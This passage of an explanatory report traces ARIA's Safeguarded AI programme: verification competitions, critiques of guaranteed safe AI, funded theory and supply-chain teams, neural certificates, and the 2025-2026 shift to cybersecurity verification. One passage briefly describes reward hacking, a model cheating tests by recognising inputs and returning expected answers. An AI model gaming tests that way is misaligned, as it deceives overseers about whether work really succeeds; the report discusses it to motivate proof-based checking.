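*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks that the tools attempted to verify, which had between 100 and 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns. The largest was the same as the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and its benchmark dates from 2022. Hatfield-Dodds's example of a "very small" model had a few billion parameters,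 about 20 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

The largest figure also overstates what the tools can do, because some of the problems for that network allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, are harder to analyse. The team that proposed two image-classifying transformers deliberately kept them to two or three layers, and neither has more than 76,000 parameters.

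Verification can also take too long, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran the tool that won both competitions on 60,000 properties of six such networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each property. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%, and on 14% for the worst network. Critics could fairly ask how well verification would work with a network a thousand times larger and a more interesting property than robustness to small changes in a photograph.

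Hatfield-Dodds also objected that many verification methods treat a network's calculations as exact, while real computers round them. This problem resembles the bug in binary search. It had become a practical problem by 2026, when Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules. The old rules allowed a small tolerance for rounding, so one tool could prove a property and another could submit an acceptable counterexample to it. Now a counterexample must work without any tolerance to overturn another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that the closest cases still depend on how a computer runs the network.

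Defenders reply that nobody has to verify the large network, because an AI system can help to design a small controller that engineers can verify instead. A separate competition tests this idea. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 problems in which tools analyse a small network together with the physical system it controls.

One of them is a neural-network cruise control with five layers of 20 neurons each. The car ahead, 79 to 100 metres away, suddenly brakes. The tools have to prove that for the next five seconds the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, that minimum gap is 52 metres. The proof must cover every starting position and speed in the given ranges. This is guaranteed safe AI on a very small scale, with equations of motion as the world model and the minimum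 gap as the specification.

The reply works for problems of this size, but ARIA planned to tackle much larger ones. Sasaki and colleagues say that verification tools still cannot handle the very large networks used in many real applications, and that even small networks are still very difficult to analyse when they are part of a physical system. In the 2026 neural-network competition, the problems most like ARIA's certificates used networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for systems described by two to six numbers.

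The same competition had a set of problems about power grids, which ARIA hoped to control. In these problems, neural networks with up to 680,000 parameters predict how to run a grid, and the tools check whether small changes in demand could make the predictions break voltage or power-flow limits by more than a set tolerance. Grid engineers would find these checks relevant, but the problems' designers concede that the changes in demand do not exactly match the physics. Each check also covers only one prediction, whereas ARIA wanted to cover a controller's actions over days or years.

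Verification tools are improving and becoming easier to build. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, 2025) describes a method that breaks verification problems into a series of smaller ones. In a test with seven networks and 140 properties, it solved nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University took two months to write the tool that came second in a 2026 competition, using the AI system Claude. Neither advance is enough to extend verification from a cruise control to a national grid.

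The other way around the problem is to verify what the large network produces. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) described AI systems that write a program together with a proof that it is correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Because a checker verifies each proof, the network that writes the program can be arbitrarily large and opaque.

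This answers the objection about size for any job that an ordinary program can do. It doesn't answer the other objections, because people still have to write the specification and, if the program acts in the world, a model of the world.

### Whether anyone would use it

Ordinary programs are bad at some tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs. Hatfield-Dodds was happy to use verified software wherever it performed better, but expected machine learning to remain better at tasks like these. People would then need another way to deal with the risks of machine-learning systems.

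Making networks easier to verify can also make them less accurate. Two of the networks that Kaulen trained for verification are meant to withstand fairly large changes to an image (an ε of 8/255). They classify about 57% of the images in a standard test correctly, and Kaulen's tool could prove the answer correct and stable for about 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the same images correctly, so a company that cared only about accuracy would choose one of those.

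Developers also cannot easily confine a powerful AI system to writing verified programs. A customer could ask it what a robot should do next, carry out the answer and ask again. Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that only "a trivial for-loop" (an instruction to repeat) separates such a tool from an AI system that acts by itself.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that verification takes less effort with repeated use. Developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI system, but they could reuse a specification and a world model. This is plausible for systems such as aircraft or pumping stations, where the physics stays the same, but less plausible for a computer network under attack, where the world model would need constant revision.

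Defenders can also point, as ARIA did, to industries that will not accept unreliable AI. That supports the economic case for the programme but not the strategic one. Verified controllers could run every power grid in the world while other developers raced to build unverified general AI. To prevent that race, governments would have to require guarantees or developers would have to agree to provide them. The paper proposes that, above some level of risk, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, but research on proofs cannot create that requirement.

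Tegmark and Omohundro recognised that turning an AI system's knowledge into readable code might require AI as capable as people, which could come too late. AI systems have since become very good at finding proofs, but there is much less evidence that they can write trustworthy models of hospitals or societies. The critics' doubts now apply mainly to world models and specifications.

The two sides were closer on policy than the titles of their papers suggest. Tegmark and Omohundro called provable safety "the only path", but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says its approach may not be the only route to guarantees and recommends funding a range of methods, including ordinary testing. Hatfield-Dodds also favoured a mix of methods. They still disagreed about how large a share formal verification deserved.

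### How machine-learning researchers received the idea

ARIA said that people considered quantitative guarantees impossible or impractical, so by its account they had judged the idea, rather than being unable to judge it. Researchers might have ignored the idea because they couldn't judge it, because they had judged it and disagreed, or because they had never looked at it. The reason should matter to a funder. A programme director with unusual knowledge may see something a panel would miss when the field cannot judge an idea. But if informed people have disagreed with the idea, the director is overruling people who may be right.

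Some leading machine-learning researchers could judge the approach. Yoshua Bengio, who later joined the programme, co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Stuart Russell, Christian Szegedy (then at the AI company xAI) and others. Their support is good evidence that the general idea made sense to people in the field, but weaker evidence of what a typical reviewer would think, since they were already sympathetic and several of their co-authors specialise in formal methods.

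Papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, are better evidence of what ordinary reviewers accept. NeurIPS accepted the 2023 work on joining policies that each have a certificate, and Duong's paper two years later. König also presented a comparison there of eight verification tools on 79 image classifiers. All of this work included experiments, and much of it compared how many problems a new method and its rivals solved. Neural network verification also has benchmarks and an annual ranking. It is therefore fully legible to mainstream machine learning, even though its results are proofs.

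The mathematics for the world models was much harder to assess, and "cannot judge it" seems a fair description of most reviewers. Few machine-learning researchers know category theory, and hardly anyone understood the infra-Bayesianism in Dalrymple's original plan. There was also no benchmark for a language that could describe both an epidemic and a power grid.

Hatfield-Dodds, by contrast, had considered the idea carefully enough to give specific reasons in the talk for rejecting the larger claims of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper thanks Hatfield-Dodds for feedback in its acknowledgements. Other sceptics with experience of verification gave similar reasons, mostly about the world model and the specification. These were the proposal's weakest points, and its defenders also listed them as serious challenges.

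The largest group of researchers had probably never looked at the subject. In 2023 ARIA described a "relative lack of attention" to it, and Dalrymple's count of conference papers supports that description. ARIA also said that much of the promising work had only just become feasible. If so, researchers had not necessarily been wrong to ignore the subject until then.

Informed sceptics can also be wrong. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that nobody would trust proofs about programs the way mathematicians trust theorems, because such proofs are too long and dull for anyone to read and discuss. Software was later able to check these proofs, so people did not have to read them. No similar tool exists or seems likely soon for deciding whether a world model is accurate or a specification is complete.

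This evidence comes from a few individuals, some conference papers and a keyword count, so it supports only a rough conclusion. A panel of machine-learning researchers could have assessed a proposal to verify small controllers, and might well have funded it. The panel would have struggled to assess the proposal for a universal modelling language, the part ARIA funded first.

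## Whom the programme funded and what they produced

ARIA funded 22 teams to work on the universal modelling language. Most were mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, and only one project came out of AI alignment research.

### The awards

When ARIA invited theory proposals in April 2024, it expected to fund 10 to 16 projects, but its list of successful teams has 22. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, an average of up to about £160,000 a project. ARIA estimated that a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026, would cost another £1.9 million.

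Four more calls followed within a year. ARIA offered £5.4 million for a first phase of applications, and nine teams shared it, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also offered £3.4 million, to be shared by two to six teams, for what it calls sociotechnical work, or research on how people should set and enforce the specifications. The largest of these calls, worth £14.2 million, was for software to implement the modelling language and for the interfaces through which people would use it. In the last call, ARIA offered up to five machine-learning teams a share of £1 million to plan a research organisation. It later said only that it had funded "a handful".

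| Part of the programme | Date of call | Money offered | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | April 2024 | up to £3.5m for the first year, then about £1.9m | 22 |
| Applications, first phase | August 2024 | £5.4m | 9 |
| Sociotechnical work | October 2024 | £3.4m | 2 to 6 expected |
| Software and interfaces | February 2025 | £14.2m | 3 to 6 expected |
| Machine learning, first phase | April 2025 | £1m | up to 5 |

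These sums total about £29 million. They are what ARIA offered, so the payments may have differed. ARIA planned to spend about £27 million more on later phases, including £18 million on a single machine-learning organisation and just over £8 million on the best applications, but it cancelled both.

Less than a tenth of the £59 million went to theory, the hardest part for a machine-learning panel to judge. But the software teams were supposed to build what the theorists designed, so about a third of the budget depended on the mathematics working.

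ARIA deliberately left verified software out of its applications call. It thought the field was "highly suitable" for a simplified version of the gatekeeper, but believed the AI community already considered such work possible and valuable. ARIA wanted to change people's minds, so it asked for work on physical systems instead. Two years later, it put £22 million into eight projects on proving software and hardware secure.

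### How ARIA chose the teams

Specialists from inside and outside ARIA gave independent, advisory opinions on each proposal. Dalrymple then directed the selection and had to justify it internally before it became final. ARIA planned to tell the theory applicants the result about six weeks after the deadline.

The reviewers considered whether a project would contribute something unique to the programme, how it differed from work funded elsewhere, whether the plan was clear and feasible, how it handled ethical and legal risks, and whether the applicants had the skill and motivation to do it. Applicants from abroad also had to show a benefit to the UK. ARIA expected proposals to "spike", meaning to do well on some criteria rather than all of them, and Dalrymple could choose a set whose strengths complemented one another.

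Theory applicants also had to explain how the proposed work differed from what they would have done without ARIA's money. They could offer to prove, for instance, three properties of a new mathematical construction instead of promising benchmark results, but they had to state the problem precisely enough that somebody could, in principle, enter it into a proof assistant (software for writing and checking proofs). If the problem turned out to be the wrong one, they could change it after talking to Dalrymple.

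Once the projects were running, ARIA planned to survey the funded teams in confidence twice a year about how useful they found one another's work, in order to estimate each team's Shapley value. This measure from game theory is the average value a team adds when it joins the programme, taken over every order in which the teams could join. If two teams' results are worthless separately but worth £1 million together, each team's Shapley value is £500,000. The measure suits theoretical work that is useful only in combination, but everyone answering the survey had a stake in the programme.

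### The theory teams

The descriptions that ARIA published allow a rough sorting by main field. Several projects could go in more than one row.

| Main field | Projects | Marked closed by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | 10 | 2 |
| Verification and control | 4 | 1 |
| Probabilistic programming and related work | 4 | 3 |
| Logic | 2 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 |
| Complex systems | 1 | 0 |
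| Machine learning | 0 | 0 |

The category theorists mostly study ways of joining models. Several use string diagrams, pictures of boxes and wires that mathematicians can manipulate by exact rules, much as they rearrange an equation. The verification and control projects look for certificates, or for better ways to check systems that involve chance. Two of the projects in that row develop logics or type systems for proving things about probabilistic programs, which describe random processes. Fernando Rosas's complex systems project at the University of Sussex studies how much detail a model can leave out and still predict what matters.

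This mix follows closely from the call. Many of the themes ARIA said it would welcome, such as string diagrams, fibrations and categorical systems theory, belong to category theory. ARIA also said it was open to other approaches, but the funding was concentrated in this one branch of mathematics.

None of the 22 descriptions mentions a language model. Some projects concern machine learning, such as one on a common logic for specifying what neural networks should do, but they approach it through logic or verification. Language models are absent partly because ARIA had reserved the experiments for its machine-learning area. When ARIA cancelled that area, the programme had many people designing a language for world models but few whose main job was to find out whether AI systems could write good world models.

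Researchers at UK universities lead thirteen of the projects, including three at Oxford. Another three projects are based in Pisa and Tallinn. Independent researchers, small companies and non-profit organisations lead the other six.

One of those non-profits is the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, where Vanessa Kosoy leads *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*. It is the only one of the 22 projects that began as an agenda for aligning very capable AI, and that agenda has had few other institutional funders. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn about a world too complicated for it to describe exactly. ARIA funded work on two parts of this theory.

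The first is "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner makes a series of predictions using hypotheses that are only partly specified. For example, a hypothesis might be that tomorrow will bring rain or snow, leaving open which.

The second is regret bounds for infra-Bayesianism, the theory Dalrymple used in the Open Agency Architecture, in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Regret is how much less a learner achieved than it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. The guarantee is for the worst case that the set allows. If a theorem shows that total regret after *T* decisions is at most √*T*, then the average regret per decision is at most 1/√*T*, which is 0.1 after 100 decisions and 0.01 after 10,000.

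Such a theorem would cover every environment that fits one of the hypotheses, so it would be a guarantee about learning rather than about one trained system. But it would allow some damaging mistakes early on, which is a serious weakness if a single mistake could be fatal. Any application to real AI systems is a long way off.

In August 2026 ARIA marked Kosoy's project as closed, along with six others, and gave no reasons. Those six are Ohad Kammar's on the foundations of probabilistic programming, Fabio Zanasi's on string diagrams, Nobuko Yoshida's on communication protocols, Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs's on a programming language for category theory, Alexandra Silva's on randomised distributed systems, and Stefano Gogioso's on verifying neural networks. ARIA listed the remaining 15 projects as active.

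### Bengio's role

Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, became the programme's scientific director in August 2024. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) describes the job as advising on science and strategy across the programme, with a particular focus on machine learning and applications. Dalrymple remained programme director and continued to direct the choice of projects.

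Bengio probably had little influence on which theorists received money, since ARIA had planned to choose them by 10 July, four weeks before it announced his appointment. His own research, on efficient ways to obtain strong assurances that an AI system won't take harmful actions, was closer to the later funding calls. ARIA invited some applicants for the machine-learning award to discuss their plans with a group that included him. ARIA later cut back two areas, the same two that Bengio was to focus on.

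### Who decides what is safe

The sociotechnical teams were to work on how people should agree on the specification, a problem the mathematicians couldn't solve. ARIA wanted experts in economics, law, politics and the social sciences for this.

Among other topics, ARIA suggested research on societal risk curves, which regulators already use for nuclear power and aviation. The example specification in the 2024 thesis treated harming one person the same as harming a million, but a risk curve sets a separate limit for each scale of accident. It might allow accidents that kill ten or more people once in 1,000 years, but those that kill 1,000 or more only once in a million years. People would still have to agree on the curve, and ARIA asked for research on how to find out what risks a society will accept.

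ARIA was also interested in bargaining methods for cases where people's goals can't be reconciled, and in ways to share the benefits if certified AI replaced many workers. It would accept a mathematical theory, an algorithm, a decision procedure that a company could write into its bylaws, or a philosophical argument. It suggested that teams could look for weaknesses in the governance of the planned machine-learning organisation, but ARIA never funded that organisation.

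### Neural certificates for chips

The clearest practical success connected with the funded teams is in checking chip designs. None of the results discussed here involved a certified AI system controlling real equipment.

Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads the ARIA project on certificates for systems that involve chance. The project's starting point is easier to see in systems without chance. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) studies hardware systems of this kind. The paper appeared about three months after ARIA chose its theory teams, so most of the work probably predates the grant.

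To prove that a chip will behave correctly however long it runs, engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this will always be true" or "this will eventually happen". A test can't settle whether something will eventually happen, because the event might come after the test ends.

Suppose a circuit counts from 0 to 7, flashes a light at 7 and starts again. The specification is that the light will always flash again. The method first builds an automaton, a simple abstract machine, that checks for violations. The automaton enters an alarm state at some arbitrary moment and stays there until the light flashes. The circuit breaks the specification only if the automaton can stay in that state forever.

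The certificate is a score that is 7 before the alarm and 7 minus the number on the counter during it. The score never rises, and during the alarm it falls by 1 at every tick. Since it can't fall below zero, no alarm can last forever, and the light must flash again.

Real circuits have far too many states for anyone to guess the score, so Giacobbe and colleagues trained a neural network to compute it. They ran the circuit from random starting points and collected pairs of consecutive states. For each pair, the training penalty was

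max(0, *V*(next) − *V*(now) + *ε* · *A*)

where *V* is the score, *ε* is a small positive number, and *A* is 1 if the alarm is on and 0 otherwise. The penalty is zero when the score falls by at least *ε* during an alarm and doesn't rise at any other time.

A network that does this on every sampled pair may still fail on others, so an automatic solver searches all possible pairs for an exception. If it finds one, the researchers add it to the training data and retrain the network. If there is none, the proof is complete. The solver only has to look one tick ahead from each state, which is much easier than following the circuit indefinitely.

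Giacobbe and colleagues compared this method with two academic tools, ABC and nuXmv, and two commercial ones on 194 standard hardware problems. For time limits of less than five hours, it solved on average 60% more problems than ABC, 34% more than nuXmv, and 11% more than the better commercial tool. It was faster than that commercial tool on 75% of the problems and at least ten times faster on 29%.

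This is good evidence that neural networks can find certificates for problems engineers care about. Chip designers already spend roughly half their time on verification, so a faster method has an obvious market. But hardware is a favourable case because the design describes exactly what the circuit does, so nobody has to write a world model. The proof also doesn't cover manufacturing faults.

Giacobbe's ARIA project aims to extend such certificates to random systems, where a score that falls at every step may not exist. Suppose a hospital is waiting for a delivery that arrives each day with probability one half. The delivery could be late by any number of days, so no score can be sure to fall by 1 every day until it reaches zero. But let the score be 2 while the hospital is waiting and 0 once the delivery has come. Tomorrow's expected score is then

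0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

The score falls by 1 a day on average, which proves that the expected wait is at most two days and that the probability of waiting forever is zero.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises. The danger score for the hospital's drug stock was one, but it could only be used to show that something bad was unlikely ever to happen. Giacobbe's team wants certificates for any property that temporal logic can express, such as "whenever stock is low, a delivery will eventually follow", each with a guaranteed probability. The team also wants its theory to include all existing supermartingale certificates as special cases.

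### Joining proofs together

Two funded researchers, Capucci and Myers, have partly solved the problem of building a safety proof for a whole system from proofs about its parts, which was still open in 2024. They present their solution in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026).

Engineers already use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Let *s* be the state of a component and *i* its input. The function *u* gives the next state, and *v* gives the output. The engineer chooses a safety condition φ, an assumption α and a guarantee γ, and then proves that

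φ(*s*) and α(*i*) imply φ(*u*(*s*, *i*))

φ(*s*) implies γ(*v*(*s*))

The first line means that if a component is safe now and its input meets the assumption, it will be safe at the next step. The second means that a safe component's output meets the guarantee.

Suppose two heated rooms share a thin wall. Each minute, the gap between a room's actual and desired temperatures becomes 0.8 times its old value plus 0.1 times the neighbouring room's gap. For each room, "safe" means a gap of at most 2 degrees in either direction. The room assumes that its neighbour's gap is at most 2 degrees, and guarantees the same about its own. If both gaps are at most 2 now, the next gap is at most

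0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.8

so each room passes its own check. One then checks the connection between them, which here means only that each room's guarantee implies the other's assumption. If both rooms start safe, they stay safe forever.

Each room relies on the other, but the argument avoids circularity because each guarantee about this minute supports a conclusion only about the next one. The same reasoning works for two power grids that depend on each other, if engineers can prove that each grid will be running at the next step when both are running now. With a thinner wall between the rooms, where 0.3 of the neighbour's gap leaks through, the bound becomes 2.2 degrees and the proof fails, as it should, because two rooms that are both 2 degrees too warm would then get steadily warmer.

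Computer scientists have used this kind of reasoning for decades. Capucci and Myers contributed a single set of rules for many kinds of system. They represent a component as a "lens", a pair of functions, one carrying information out and the other carrying it in. The wiring between components is also a lens, and components are connected by composing lenses. If every component and the wiring pass their checks, the whole system does too.

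The rules cover ordinary digital machines, systems with random transitions and hidden states, and systems described by differential equations. For the last kind, the certificates are Lyapunov functions for input-to-state stability, meaning that a limited disturbance has only a limited effect in the long run. In the example with the thicker wall, a room whose neighbour is never more than 2 degrees off will itself be at most 1 degree off in the long run. A second rule lets engineers prove safety for a simplified model and transfer the result to a detailed one that matches it, a capability ARIA had also asked for.

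Capucci and Myers did not test the rules on an engineering problem, and they leave practical implementation to future work. Engineers would still have to find suitable assumptions and guarantees, which can be the hardest part. ARIA's effort to make separate groups work together seems to have had some effect, since the two researchers each led a different ARIA project and, in the paper, they thank members of at least three others for discussions.

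### Drug supply chains

The applications teams had to find out whether the work would be useful outside mathematics. One of them, SAILS, is studying how AI could help drug companies manage their supply chains. The software company HASH leads the team, in partnership with computer scientists at Oxford.

Delivering medicines suits ARIA's case for certified AI. Some medicines are ruined if they get too warm, and some treatments consist of a single patient's own cells, so nobody can keep spares. HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, said in ARIA's *HASH* (2026) that 99% accuracy is good enough for an AI sales tool but not for an AI system that gets drugs to a hospital.

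HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes more than 100 interviews that the team held during 2025 with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. The team found that much of the reasoning behind decisions was in people's heads or in spreadsheets that filled the gaps between official systems. Some companies wanted supply chains that would run almost by themselves, while others used AI only for jobs such as writing up minutes. Large companies were not consistently more ambitious about AI than small ones.

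The team built a library of supply-chain processes and worked with Oxford and other funded researchers to turn them into mathematical models. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) names the main methods. One is the Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. A token could stand for a shipment of vaccine. If the shipment gets too warm, the token moves to "quarantine" and can leave only when a second token, standing for a completed quality review, is also present. A computer can then check whether any sequence of events could get the vaccine to a patient without a review.

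Another method uses PRISM, a tool that David Parker of Oxford helped create, to calculate the probabilities of different outcomes. For example, if a shipment has a 2% chance of overheating on each of three independent journeys, it has about a 5.9% chance of overheating at least once. Yoshida, also at Oxford, contributed work on probabilistic session types, which describe the order in which parties may exchange messages and how likely each message is.

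HASH also created synthetic data for testing the models. Vilkinsons explained that companies' own data are often messy or incomplete, and may leave out the decisions that determine how a system works. The team could not build a realistic model from the records alone, which is practical evidence for the critics' main objection, since a supply chain is a human invention with written procedures and should be easier to describe than a human body. Interviews can fill some of the gaps, but they take a lot of experts' time.

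The same company is building UHURA, an interface for the whole programme that is meant to let people without mathematical training define, review and monitor certified AI systems. The main difficulty is deciding how much detail to show each user. A supply chain that looks like a ten-step process may have 50 steps and 20 branches, and a planner and an engineer need to see different amounts of it. The developers also found that people in the programme used words such as "model" and "specification" in completely different senses, sometimes for a while before anyone noticed.

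The team identifies six possible uses for AI in its report, including predicting when shipments will get too warm and responding to sudden shortages. ARIA says on its programme page that SAILS has "identified and validated" the most promising applications. HASH is more cautious. Its report describes pilots as a way to find out whether the applications are feasible and safe, and in June 2026 Vilkinsons said the aim for the next year was to move from technical foundations to real-world applications.

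## The change of course, November 2025 to late 2026

By the summer of 2025, ARIA was funding people to design the modelling language and to look for applications, but nobody to build the AI systems that would connect the two. It planned to create a new organisation for that work.

### An £18 million organisation

On 25 June 2025, ARIA invited proposals for a single grant of £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget. The winner would run the whole machine-learning area from early 2026 to the end of 2027, adapting frontier models to the tasks in the 2024 design, such as writing world models and searching for proofs. In a job-board advertisement, *Phase 1* (2025), ARIA added that the work would include using "securely-boxed AI" to train control systems that people could check against mathematical models.

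ARIA pictured a secure facility where the frontier models would stay, with only narrower applications leaving it, each with a mathematical guarantee. Because a leak could be dangerous, ARIA wanted as much detail about the organisation as about the research. The organisation had to be a UK-based non-profit with excellent security and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do it. Applicants had up to 10 pages for five technical questions and up to 40 pages for nine organisational ones. They also had to find other funders willing to promise at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award.

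The teams that ARIA had already paid to plan the organisation had three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

The theorists were due to deliver the full definition of the modelling language in September 2026, and the software teams were due to finish implementing it in August or September 2027. The new organisation would then have had the finished tools for only about four months before the programme ended.

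With one of its technical questions, ARIA came close to predicting what happened next. It asked applicants to choose numerical measures of progress, find out how well off-the-shelf tools scored on them, and forecast the scores for the next two years. The forecast had to allow for general improvements in AI, "assuming no slowdown". Suppose off-the-shelf tools could solve 20% of a set of proof problems, and a team expected to reach 80% by the end of 2027. If ordinary commercial models were going to reach 75% by then anyway, the £18 million would buy a gain of only five percentage points, rather than 60.

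### The cancellation

Applications were due on 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to tell applicants the result on 17 November. On 28 November it announced that it had abandoned the selection. Dalrymple spoke candidly about the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

Dalrymple had told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that they would more likely than not choose no team. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible so close to the deadline, but quickly agreed. Ilan Gur, the chief executive, said "Great, let's do it" when they called him.

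The interview does not give the date of this conversation or the number of teams that applied. Dalrymple's remark about the deadline suggests the conversation took place around the start of October, about two months before the announcement.

Dalrymple's main reason was that general AI models were improving faster than expected. Every new frontier model in the previous 12 months had exceeded Dalrymple's predictions. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a software task an AI system can complete, showed the same trend over four or five models. Dalrymple now expected many of the capabilities planned for the new organisation to "come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

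METR's figures were good evidence that AI systems would keep getting better at programming, and writing a machine-checked proof is a lot like programming. There was also some direct evidence about proofs. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when the coding agent Claude Code was new, an engineer reported with surprise that it could complete many complex proof steps by itself, although it still needed a human "project manager". But METR's figures were weak evidence of whether AI systems would learn to write an accurate model of a hospital or train a controller that anyone could certify, so Dalrymple's forecast was closer to a guess for those jobs.

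Even so, cancelling the competition was probably sensible. A new organisation would have had to recruit a team and build a secure workplace before it could do much research, and would then have been competing with companies that spend far more than £18 million on training models. But the decision hurt the teams that had spent months on proposals.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling area, where Dalrymple wanted a broader toolkit, covering software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge as well as controllers for physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between two points on the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for such connections, and many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. Dalrymple also thought work on information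 technology would give results sooner than work on physical infrastructure, an advantage if AI was about to change society quickly.

Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their models on the new tools. A model that earns rewards for passing tests can learn to cheat, for example by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. It cannot cheat a proof checker in that way, because a proof has to cover every input, though it could still exploit a gap in the specification. ARIA had always intended the tools to be open source, but it had planned to do the machine-learning work in secret. Now it hoped to make publicly available models better at writing proofs.

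### A second cancellation and a new director

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications. The existing teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

Its explanation went beyond faster progress. The applications were supposed to show that companies could offer powerful AI in a much safer form than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA, advances in AI had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use technology can do both good and serious harm.)

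This hypothesis was important to the original plan. Suppose a company offers its best model only through the gatekeeper, which lets a grid operator get a certified controller but stops a criminal from planning an attack on the grid. If the criminal can get an equally capable model elsewhere, the certificate still protects the grid from faults in its controller, but restricting the company's model no longer protects it from the criminal. The operator then has more use for software that can withstand an attack.

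"Falsified" is a little strong, because AI companies had not stopped restricting access altogether. In April 2026, Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations. But two months later it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards, so the restriction caused only a short delay. ARIA's conclusion was therefore a reasonable basis for planning.

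Around this time Dalrymple decided to step down as programme director and become a technical advisor, and Ammann took over. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began, and ARIA said she had "effectively been running" it alongside Dalrymple. She had also founded Principles of Intelligence, an organisation that brings together AI researchers, neuroscientists and physicists to study intelligent behaviour. The tooling teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives.

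ARIA had also changed its chief executive, replacing Gur with Kathleen Fisher, who had run DARPA's HACMS programme. Dalrymple had already proposed the firewall in November 2025, when Fisher was still the incoming chief executive, and had cited HACMS as evidence that it could work. Fisher may have encouraged this turn to cybersecurity before taking over, but ARIA's published accounts do not show it.

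### The second thesis

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 begins with the problem that AI agents can write software much faster than people can verify it. ARIA expects the same problem to spread to engineering, science and decision-making. Society then suffers security failures that could have been prevented and misses out on useful AI systems because nobody dares to adopt them.

| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 2 (2026) |
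|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Show that frontier AI can be useful in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and make such guarantees a condition of deployment | Make formal verification fast and cheap enough to keep up with what AI systems produce |
| **What people verify** | Mainly AI controllers for physical systems | Software and hardware first; later also controllers and other systems |
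| **How it would make the world safer** | Rival developers agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Critical systems become harder to attack, and others build on the open tools |
| **Role of frontier AI** | A dedicated organisation adapts it and keeps it in a secure facility | Teams use whatever general or specialised models are available |
| **First application** | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |

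The first two rows leave out some of what stayed the same. Ammann kept the meta-ontology, the proof certificates and even the limit on harm compared with doing nothing. Controllers with a monitor and a backup are still among the possible later applications. The two versions differ most in the third row. Even if every project under the second thesis succeeds, a company will be able to release a very powerful AI system without any certificate.

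Much of the new thesis is about the software that AI agents would use. Today's proof tools are designed for people, who usually work on a few text files at a time. ARIA wants something more like a database that many agents can change at once, and that accepts a change only if the agent supplies any required proof.

Suppose the database holds a model of a drug company's deliveries, with a theorem that no overheated vaccine reaches a patient without a quality review. An agent proposes a shortcut for urgent deliveries. If the shortcut skips the review, the database rejects it and identifies the rule it would break. Otherwise, the agent can prove that the theorem still holds, and the database has to check only what the change affects. Each agent works on its own copy, so hundreds of them can try different ideas without waiting for one another. The database records the failures as well as the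 successes.

People would supervise this work through new interfaces, which would direct their attention to the decisions that need human judgement. The aim is for a small team to steer and audit a much larger group of agents. ARIA had already funded six teams to study how such systems should fit into society, and Ammann kept that work in the tooling area.

One problem ARIA raised for this research is how to connect a proof to the right machine. A regulator might receive a valid proof about version 3 of a pacemaker's software while the manufacturer is installing version 4. The manufacturer may also want to keep its program secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could help, but nobody has yet adapted them to systems as large as ARIA has in mind.

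By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tooling but still had some for applications. It left open whether to run another applications call in 2027, because it could not predict how much AI systems would be able to verify by then.

### Builders and attackers

On 20 May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for work on cybersecurity. It planned to pay three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build important software and prove that it has key security properties. A separate "red team" would get £2–3 million to attack everything the blue teams built.

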